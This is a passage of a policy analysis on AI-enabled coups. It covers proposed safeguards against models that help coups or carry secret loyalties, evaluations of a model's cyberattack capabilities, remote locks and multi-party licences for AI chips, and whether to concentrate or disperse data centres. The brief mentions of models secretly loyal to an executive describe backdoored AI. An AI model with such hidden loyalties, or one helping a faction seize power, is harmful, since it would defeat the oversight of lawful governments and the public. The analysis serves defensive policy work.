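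Some officers do belong on the list. Unlike the colonel, a general whose command already runs AI systems has access to them, through his accounts, his staff and a plausible reason to give orders. Fences and guards help protect a site against the colonel, but they don't stop an executive with a valid password. In a stable democracy, a government that prepared only for an armed assault would be preparing for the less likely threat. In a country whose army has already split, the colonel deserves more attention than Davidson and his colleagues give him.

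### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to include rules against helping with coups in the documents that describe how a model should behave and in their contracts with governments. They recommend that independent teams inspect models for secret loyalties, and that security be strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with the models. They also want developers to disclose what their best systems can do and share access with several independent bodies. They recommend that governments strengthen oversight by the legislature as well as the executive, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

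*AI Behind Closed Doors* adds rules for AI use inside a company. Staff would get different levels of access according to need, perhaps after security clearance. A board would oversee decisions about internal use, a separate team would monitor the systems, and the company would share its safety findings with selected officials. These measures would probably work better against a rogue engineer than against a chief executive who chooses the board. Sharing information with the government could also help a coup if the head of government is planning it, which is why the legislature's role matters.

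Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on his way to seizing power. They think some safeguards, such as limits on use that the software itself enforces, would survive because nobody could remove them alone. They also think a leader may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity appears.

The Anthropic dispute shows how hard such limits can be to keep. The Washington appeals court treated Claude's trained refusals as manipulation of a product, so a developer that trained a military model to refuse unlawful orders might face the same legal risk. The judges were not ruling on a coup, however. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring such refusals, but a president who wanted an obedient system could veto the bill.

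### What models could do in 2026

The clearest evidence on capabilities concerns cyberattack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, that improvement could be chance, but the newer version also finished a second, previously unsolved exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

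These networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview started with access and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The trend in task length is also uncertain, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they were too easy to show its limits.

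Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. That result mostly reflects the model's ability to turn known flaws into working attacks, and its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

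The seven months are a rough guide to how long exclusive access might last. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend, so Anthropic's lead over its rival was worth perhaps four or five months of progress. A leader eroding a democracy as slowly as Venezuela's leader did could not rely on so short a lead, but it would be long enough for a plot timed to an election or a succession, if the plotters were ready when the lead began.

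The cyber results provide little evidence about the other two premises. Breaking into an undefended network takes far less ability than replacing an army or a civil service, and it doesn't show whose orders a system would follow. In 2025, Davidson had thinner evidence on persuasion and planning. He recalled two studies that put AI near the top of the human range at persuading people, but could not remember the details. He expected skill at political strategy to arrive later than skill at coding, because it is harder to train.

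*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, argues that Mythos reduces the number of people a plot would need. A small group could find weak points in important infrastructure, time the disruption for a political crisis, and use its existing connections to claim authority. The essay also suggests that hacking a military's autonomous weapons now looks like a near-term threat. This claim goes further than the evidence, because such an attack would require autonomous weapons to be widespread and the hackers to succeed against defended systems.

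A commenter who identifies as a hacker replied that motivated people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems, and that the break-in rarely decides the outcome. This seems right for coups. Plotters still have to convince officers that they are winning, and a blackout might even hinder them by blocking their own announcement. Mythos makes disruption easier, but the essay claims only that it makes the early steps of the plot more plausible.

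The essay's main concern is who decides on access. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. This protects some of the infrastructure that plotters might attack, but it also lets one private company choose who gets the strongest tools and time to prepare. A commenter on the essay compares such a model to a radio station in Libya in 1969, the year of Muammar Gaddafi's coup, and predicts that it can stay unique only until someone in power takes control of it, its owner seeks power, or rivals catch up. Based on Epoch AI's figures, rivals would probably catch up within months. Until then, a plotter would have more reason to infiltrate or pressure the developer than to occupy a data centre.

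Another commenter expected the first AI-enabled takeovers to happen in "rogue countries". The essay's author agreed, and guessed that the countries most at risk would have weak governments with no relationship with the leading AI companies, a few critical digital sites and poor civilian control of the army. This is speculation, but it points to a weakness in any plan based on guarding buildings, because a faction in such a country could use a model that runs abroad, through an ordinary or stolen account. The lawful government would then have no site to retake and no contact at the company.

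## Remote locks and shutdown for AI chips

A government that can't keep soldiers out of a data centre might still be able to stop them from using the chips inside. Nuclear states do something similar with permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on warheads. No AI chip on sale is known to have an equivalent. Nvidia said in its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no remote off-switch and should never have one.

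Researchers have proposed several kinds of lock, mostly to enforce export controls or treaties, so any claim about how they would work in a mutiny is an inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some are deployable now, some are near-term and need engineering but no basic research, some need research and development because nobody has built a working prototype, and the rest are speculative.

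### How the locks would work

| Mechanism | Part of control it gives, and to whom | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | None directly, but it tells the chipmaker and its government where the chips are | In use at some data centres |
| Licences that chips must renew | Capacity to deny, for whoever signs the licences | Proposed, and needs research and development |
| Remote disabling | Capacity to deny, for whoever can send the command or withhold the licence | Proposed, needs research and development, and faces strong political objections |
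| Encrypted weights with the key held elsewhere | Capacity to deny the model, but not the chips, for the key-holder | Encrypted storage is routine, but protecting a large model while it runs is harder |
| Approval by several parties | A share of the capacity to use and to deny, for each party | Proposed, with no prototype |

Location verification can rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to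 Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Alphabet uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

These checks could help a government find chips that a retreating faction had carried across a border. In most coups and mutinies they would detect no problem, because the chips stay in place when different people take control of them.

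The researcher James Petrie has designed a chip that stops working if its licence isn't renewed. It has thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. The licence gives each block an allowance of computation, which runs down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables its circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. A milder scheme from the research organisation RAND would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

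Remote disabling can mean sending chips a command to stop or refusing to renew a licence they need to run. If soldiers seize the building and the cluster loses its outside connection, a stop command never arrives, but the licence still runs out. For the same reason, a broken cable would eventually shut down a site still under government control.

The length of the licence sets the balance between these risks. If a faction seized the site at a random moment, it could use the chips for 15 days on average with a 30-day licence, and for half a day with a one-day licence. But a one-day licence would stop a loyal cluster within a day of losing contact. A weekly licence would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of expiring during the six hours of Yoon's martial law, so licences are better suited to long mutinies and civil wars than to a coup that lasts one night.

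Encrypting the weights protects the model instead of the machines, since a cluster can't load it until the developer releases the key. But the chips have to work on decrypted weights, so the developer also needs a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The H100 has one, but Ansari reports that its protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several AI chips, which is how the largest models run, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support them. Withholding the key also would not stop a faction from running a freely available model on the captured chips.

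Ansari argues that chip security should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than prevent it absolutely. That aim is sensible for a treaty, under which an inspector arrives later and needs to know whether somebody cheated. In a mutiny, everyone already knows that soldiers are in the building, so the lock has to withstand their tampering.

Some locks could build on security features already in Nvidia's chips, and Ansari rates these locks as near-term. Stronger locks would need new chips, which would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, according to an estimate Ansari cites. A project started now would therefore not protect much of the world's AI compute until about 2032 at the earliest.

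### American law and Nvidia's position

American legislation is moving towards tracking chips but not locking them. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules that would make chips report their location and stop those without a proper export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsored that May, dealt mainly with location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that avoided mandatory kill switches, barred features that could disable a chip without due process, and left the question of slowing chips down for a later study.

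In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none. That version did not require built-in tracking or remote shutdown, and it let companies count some of their existing security practices toward compliance (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed it.

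Press accounts differ on how strict the bill is. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a duty to track chips, while Eastland describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists site inspections and sworn statements as further options. A company could therefore probably comply without a signal from the chip itself. The requirement covers only chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to those in a data centre at Fort Bliss.

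Nvidia's public position on tracking has changed. In March 2026 an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and the company did not confirm it. The admission may be less surprising because the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

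On 30 November Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A program on each server reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, without changing anything on them (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

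This doesn't contradict Nvidia's statement against kill switches, since a tool that only reports a chip's location can't turn the chip off. But a regulator could later combine location reporting with remote shutdown. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by IAPS, a think tank that favours such checks, suggests that future chips in forbidden places could be locked or slowed remotely. Foster plans to propose next year that every advanced processor be required to verify a licence before it can connect. That would be the closest thing yet to a PAL for AI chips, but it will probably be much harder to pass than a tracking bill.

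### A lock that needs three of five key-holders

If one official can switch off a country's AI chips, a faction needs to capture only that official to gain the same power. Several researchers have therefore proposed shared approval, in which a chip or a training run needs signatures from more than one party. Most of the versions Ansari reviews are international. In one, all or a majority of a chosen group of governments would have to sign. A single country could do the same by giving keys to, for example, the company, a ministry, a court, a parliamentary committee and an allied government.

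A well-established method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, can divide a secret into five parts so that any three recover it but any two reveal nothing. It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through two. Each holder gets one point, and the secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis. This would suit the key to encrypted weights, but somebody has to assemble that key in one place, where it might be copied. A chip licence can avoid that risk if the chip checks for three separate signatures.

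Suppose that each of the five holders has a 10 per cent chance of signing for a faction and a 10 per cent chance of failing to sign a lawful renewal (both figures are invented), and that they act independently. With a threshold of three, the chance that a faction gets enough signatures is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five holders sign. A lawful renewal fails if three or more holders don't sign, which has the same probability here. Other thresholds give different results.

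| Signatures needed | Chance of wrongful use | Chance of wrongful shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Each extra signature required makes wrongful use less likely but wrongful shutdown more likely, which is the always/never dilemma. The best threshold depends on which error does more harm and how reliable the holders are. If each holder had a 20 per cent chance of missing a lawful renewal, requiring three signatures would bring a 5.8 per cent chance of wrongful shutdown. A government that feared an outage more than misuse by a faction might require only two, which lowers the chance of wrongful shutdown to 0.7 per cent but leaves an 8.1 per cent chance of wrongful use.

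The risk of a wrongful shutdown also accumulates because the chips need permission repeatedly. With monthly renewals and the original figures, a three-signature lock would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year. Operators could reduce this risk by asking early and trying again, but in a crisis they might not have time.

If two of the five holders are unreachable when the army splits and the threshold is three, the government needs all three remaining holders to sign, so the chance of a wrongful shutdown rises from 0.9 to 27 per cent. The faction also needs all three, and its chance of getting their signatures falls to 0.1 per cent. If the faction has captured the two missing holders and can make them sign, it needs only one more signature and has a 27 per cent chance of getting it, while the chance of a wrongful shutdown for the government stays at 27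 per cent.

Three is still the best threshold if capture is the main worry, because it is the only one at which capturing any two holders is not enough either to run the chips or to stop the government from running them. With a threshold of two, the faction could run the chips, and with four, the government could not.

The designers could let the remaining holders replace a missing colleague, which would make a shutdown less likely. But a faction might then fill the vacancies with its own people. According to Ansari, the unsolved problems of shared approval include how to choose signatories and how to treat those who don't respond.

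The least realistic assumption in the example is that the holders act independently. If there were a 2 per cent chance that all five gave in together, the chance of wrongful use at a threshold of three would rise from 0.9 to about 2.8 per cent, and requiring all five signatures could not reduce it below 2 per cent. Five officials in the same capital might all back the likely winner, as Singh's officers did. Holders in different cities, institutions and countries would give more protection, although they would also be harder to reach in an emergency.

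### Objections, and where the nuclear analogy fails

Nvidia's main objection is that an off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers might buy elsewhere if the US government could turn off their chips. Part of its argument concerns controls hidden from the chip's owner, and that part doesn't apply to a publicly known licence system.

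The rest of the argument is stronger. If every chip trusts the same signing key, an enemy who stole it or blocked its use might disrupt thousands of sites at once. Requiring several parties to sign would reduce the danger from a single theft, and slowing chips down would be less drastic than stopping them, but neither would help much if the circuit had a flaw. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, somebody has to replace the hardware. PALs carry less risk of widespread disruption because a stored warhead doesn't need regular permission over a network, and an attack on one lock doesn't automatically affect the others.

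A remote lock also serves whoever controls it, and in a self-coup that may be the usurper. A president who controlled chip licences could threaten to shut down any AI company that refused him, a much stronger threat than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of governing compute and recommend procedural safeguards for any such control.

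PALs have the same weakness, since a coded lock can't restrain leaders who hold the code. But sharing keys with institutions outside the executive is more practical for chips than for warheads, provided that the president can't dismiss the other keyholders. A licence renewal comes on a known date and can wait for several signatures, whereas a nuclear launch may have to happen within minutes, too soon for a court or parliament to approve it.

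Foreign governments worry instead that a remote lock would give Washington power over chips their countries had already bought and come to rely on. The United States already restricts who can buy advanced chips, and on 17 November 2026 it announced limits on shipments to South-East Asian countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but those limits apply to future deliveries. China's internet regulator has accused Nvidia of hiding a backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied it. The accusation shows that a customer state is likely to object to a backdoor, though it doesn't show that the H20 had one.

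A foreign lock could help or endanger a government facing a mutiny. The government could ask Washington to stop renewing licences for the chips that the rebels held. Washington would then have to decide which side was the lawful government, and it might favour the rebels.

One reply is that importers already depend on the United States for new chips, software and repairs, but losing access to these usually takes months or years to hurt them, whereas a lock could disable chips within hours. A better reply is to require several independent countries to agree before anyone can disable a chip. Ansari reports that researchers have suggested this but not designed it in detail. Ansari also regards sovereignty as a bigger obstacle to remote disabling than engineering.

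PALs mostly avoid this conflict because a state normally puts them on its own weapons. Even when the United States stores locked bombs in Turkey, it still owns them. An importer of locked chips is more like Ukraine in 1992, which had custody of warheads while Moscow held the authorisation code. But Ukraine's hospitals and banks didn't depend on the warheads, as an importer's might depend on the chips.

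The analogy fails most clearly on the objection that civilians depend on the same machines. Nvidia lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the uses of its chips. Many of those chips are not in AI data centres, and both the draft bill described by CSIS and the safeguards recommended by Sastry and colleagues exclude small-scale or consumer hardware. The objection still applies inside a large data centre, where one cluster may serve both a hospital and a military staff.

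A licence could perhaps restrict some kinds of work and not others. Ansari cites software that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy when users weren't trying to disguise their work. A lock might then stop a faction from training a new model without interrupting ordinary services. It could not so easily separate the hospital's requests from the faction's, because both would be using a finished model. Slowing every chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance would also leave most of the civilians who depended on the cluster without adequate service.

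A lock on the original machines does not stop someone from running a copy of the weights elsewhere. A permissive action link (PAL) stays with its nuclear warhead, but someone who copies readable weights can leave the lock behind. The copy would still need chips, and if those chips also required licences, its holder could not easily run it on a large scale. Licensing would take many years to have this effect, because older chips and chips from other suppliers would keep working without a licence.

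A military cluster that does no civilian work is the best candidate for a PAL-style lock. The state owns both the machines and the lock, a shutdown harms few outsiders, and no foreign supplier has to hold a key. But the lock would protect against a mutinous unit only if some key-holders were outside that unit's chain of command.

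## Whether to concentrate or disperse compute

A government that wants its AI compute to survive a mutiny also has to decide whether to gather the machines at a few guarded sites or let them spread among many sites with different owners. It has to choose years ahead because it can't move a large data centre out of a rebellious province the way it can move weapons. The Soviet government, for example, withdrew short-range warheads from most of its republics within about a year.

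### How concentrated AI compute is

The usual measure of an AI site is the electricity its computing hardware can draw. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks first, for November 2026, the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic and which has about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the top three could easily be wrong, because Epoch AI expects only about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

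Companies are developing larger sites. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The five largest planned sites are each in a different American state, and each has a different company or partnership developing it.

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Total capacity has also grown fast, so one site is still a small part of it. *Largest AI Data Center*, an online summary of the trend, estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 in September 2024. On that trend, the largest site would have had about 650,000 in March 2026, or roughly 3 per cent of the world total.

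Compute is much more concentrated by country and by company. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the American share of known AI supercomputer performance at about 75 per cent in early 2025 and China's at about 15 per cent. Most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though Epoch AI includes smaller sites elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and few other firms could build on that scale.

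A battalion that seized one building could not capture a decisive share of the world's compute, but it might capture most of what one developer uses or nearly all of what a small country has.

### The case for a few guarded sites

Supporters of concentration argue that a government can vet a few custodians more carefully than many, that inspectors can monitor one site better than fifty, and that the government can give a single site stronger defences. China's central warhead complex is based on the same reasoning. The argument depends on the guards obeying the lawful government.

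The most ambitious way to concentrate compute is a single state-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. State ownership has since become a wider political question. Spencer Ackerman demanded it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed it. In Italy, the Five Star Movement called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from large technology companies. Il Foglio's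 *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the party has confused state ownership with national control of data, which private Italian or European firms could also provide. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more regulation but have not proposed nationalisation.

The government might be able to concentrate compute without buying the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

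She takes no position on whether centralising is wise, but asks what would make such a project safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse major steps, such as training a new model. Both the leadership and the technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative. The project would also plan for emergencies, including the theft of model weights and an internal power grab.

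She wrote mainly about unsafe AI, so applying these features to a political crisis is an inference. The board would be useful against a self-coup because it would give engineers a lawful body to obey when the president's orders were in doubt. It would be much less useful if the president could dismiss its members. The staff's right to pause the project would let them deny others the use of the compute, but a faction holding the building could force them to restart the machines.

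Security is the strongest reason for a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that merging projects would leave fewer security systems to fail and give the remaining one more money and government expertise. A thief needs only one readable copy of the weights, so if several companies have comparable models, the thief can steal from the one with the weakest security. But a single project would be a more valuable target, and spies might try to steal from it earlier. If it were large enough, it could have as many buildings and employees to protect as the companies it replaced. Forethought is unsure whether merging would make theft more or less likely overall.

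### The case for many sites and owners

Those who favour dispersal argue that losing one site would not decide the outcome of a crisis, that services could move to other sites, and that rival owners would check one another and the state. These arguments hold only if the sites are independent, so that whatever brings down one does not bring down the rest.

Forethought's paper, which it calls a rough research note, gives the most careful version of the argument that rival projects check one another. With several projects, people outside any one of them have the skill to notice wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. For example, they might discover that a competitor's model was secretly loyal to that competitor's chief executive. A single project would remove these observers. It would also work more closely with the White House, since a president can pay close attention to one project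 but not to ten. The project could have internal checks and balances, but these would last only as long as its leadership respected them, whereas a company can't abolish the check that its competitors provide. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

The record only partly supports this argument. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to rival suppliers. Competitors may be better at exposing a secret plot inside another company than at supporting that company when it refuses a government order.

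### One site against ten

To compare the two cases with invented numbers, suppose a faction has a 2 per cent chance of seizing one heavily guarded site that holds all the compute. If the same compute is spread equally over ten ordinary sites, suppose the faction has an independent 5 per cent chance of seizing each.

| Outcome | One guarded site | Ten ordinary sites |
|---|---|---|
| The faction takes at least one site | 2% | 40% |
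| The faction takes more than half the compute | 2% | 0.0003% |
| The faction takes more than half the compute, if there is also a 1% chance that the whole army changes sides | 3% | 1% |

The better plan depends on what the government most fears losing. If every site holds readable weights, the top row matters most, because capturing one site is enough to get a copy. If the government mainly needs its services to keep running, the other rows matter more, and dispersal is better. A government could also treat chips and weights differently, encouraging companies to spread the chips widely while allowing readable copies of the most dangerous models at only a few sites. The other sites would then be unable to take over those models' work at short notice.

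The last row shows that a coup can quickly end the sites' independence from one another. If it wins over the whole army, all ten sites in one country fall together, and adding another ten would not help.

Shared credentials have much the same effect. If one company runs all ten sites and its head office can start or stop work at any of them, the faction can put pressure on the head office, or on an engineer with enough access, instead of going to each site. In Myanmar, one order from a ministry reached every mobile operator in the country, however many buildings each had. The number of separate parties whose consent is needed to run the machines is therefore a better measure of how dispersed control is than the number of buildings.

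Some data centers are already owned by one company and used by another. SpaceXAI owns the first Colossus site, for example, while Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the site's user. To run Anthropic's models there, a faction would presumably need help from both companies, and either could refuse. Either could also refuse a lawful government in an emergency.

Central guarding has an equally serious problem when the guards are the faction. If the chance that the guards mutiny accounts for 1.5 of the 2 per cent in the example, better fences can never reduce the total below 1.5 per cent. Better fences would also make the site harder to retake, and the government might have to wreck the chips to get the guards out. Pakistan would face this problem if its army split.

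A government can reduce the danger by keeping the guards away from the credentials, much as India kept warhead parts away from its air force. The guards would then have custody of the compute and could stop others from using it, but could not use it themselves. That would help a lot with a military model that the government feared would be misused, but it would do little for one that the government needed every day, because mutinous guards could still switch it off.

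### The strikes in the Gulf

Foreign enemies can also attack data centres, as Iran did in March 2026. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, it retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American forces. On 2 March, Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. (Help Net Security gives a slightly different account, of falling debris in Bahrain.) According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and putting out the fires caused water damage.

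These were cloud data centres serving banks, businesses and public bodies, and neither Amazon nor the press has described them as frontier AI sites. They are still good evidence about dispersal, because Amazon had designed its network to survive the loss of buildings. It divides each region into at least three zones, set some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of one another. If one data centre fails, others in the same zone normally take over its work.

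Amazon's multi-zone design failed in wartime. Drone activity disrupted its Bahrain region again on the night of 23 March, according to The National's *AWS Bahrain operations disrupted for second time this month* (2026). In April a second zone there failed, and the whole region became unavailable. On 15 September Amazon said that it could not restore Bahrain or one of its three zones in the UAE, and that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company had tried every way of recovering the data left in Bahrain. Some customers have permanently lost their data, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

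Most of Amazon's Bahrain customers were safe because they had moved their work to other regions before April, as Amazon had advised since the first strike. Dispersing compute over 100 kilometres failed, but spreading it across countries mostly succeeded. Sudan's state telecom company had a similar experience when it moved its work from Khartoum to Port Sudan.

Such a move would probably be harder for an AI developer than for a bank, because the developer also needs enough spare AI chips at the destination. This is an inference, since no frontier cluster is known to have been attacked.

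In early April 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. Their video showed satellite images of the site and promised its "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). They had also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati firm G42, as w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports. No strike on the site is known, but an enemy can benefit from threatening a site this expensive and tied to famous American companies, even without attacking it.

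Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are there to keep out intruders. A company can't shoot down a drone, so it depends on the host state's air defences, and perhaps on American ones. Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports, citing four sources, that the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of being built on one campus. Emirati officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, and underground halls or mountain sites for military data. G42, which leads the project, said that work was going ahead as planned.

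Some defences against missile attack would make a mutiny more dangerous. Air defences put soldiers with heavy weapons beside the data centre, and a hall buried to withstand Iranian missiles would also be harder for the lawful government to retake. Spreading the campus across several sites is safer against both missiles and mutiny if no single unit guards every site, though each new site needs its own defences and another commander whom the government trusts. A Gulf monarchy that fears Iran more than its own officers will reasonably accept the greater danger from a mutiny, but a government with a recent history of coups should hesitate before stationing a brigade next to its only large cluster.

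A state-run American project could attract attacks for a different reason. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that one would alarm other countries. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligent AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage it, including by attacking data centres. Concentrating compute in one project would also leave those rivals fewer sites to hit to disable it. The Gulf strikes are weak support for this argument, because Iran was retaliating for air raids and the sites belonged to an ordinary cloud business. They do show that a state at war may treat data centres as targets.

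### When the host government falls

Placing compute abroad keeps it out of reach of a mutiny at home but exposes it to one in the host country. Clancy and Naugle compare this to flying from another nation's airfield, where the host can end the arrangement.

The following scenario is an inference. If officers overthrew the Emirati government while Stargate UAE was running, they would gain custody of the site because it is on Emirati soil. The American developers would probably still be able to use their own models, as long as they held the credentials and the new rulers left the power on. Either side could shut the service down. Authority would be disputed, since the new rulers would claim the old government's contracts and Washington might not recognise the new government.

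Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser. If the ruling family quarreled, one side might already run the company that leads the project and would not need to send soldiers to take control. This could badly hurt the rest of the government, because the finished site will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, according to Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison.

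The United States attached conditions to the chips, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Conditions like these can make it harder for chips to reach China unnoticed, and they give Washington leverage over a new government that wants more chips or spare parts. But they don't give Washington custody of the chips, and it can't use a licence to recall those that have already arrived. A faction would have reason to keep the old promises if it wanted a long future in AI, but not if it expected to fall within the month.

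Some governments have placed systems abroad so that the systems would survive a disaster at home. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to open a "data embassy", a server room in a Luxembourg data centre that holds copies of important Estonian state registers. The agreement bars Luxembourg's officials from entering without Estonia's consent, a protection modelled on that of an ordinary embassy. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments run data centres on its soil under their own laws.

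Ukrainian law required the government to keep its data on servers inside the country until a week before the Russian invasion of February 2022, when parliament changed it. Ministries then quickly moved their records to commercial data centres elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft, which helped with the move, says that an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre.

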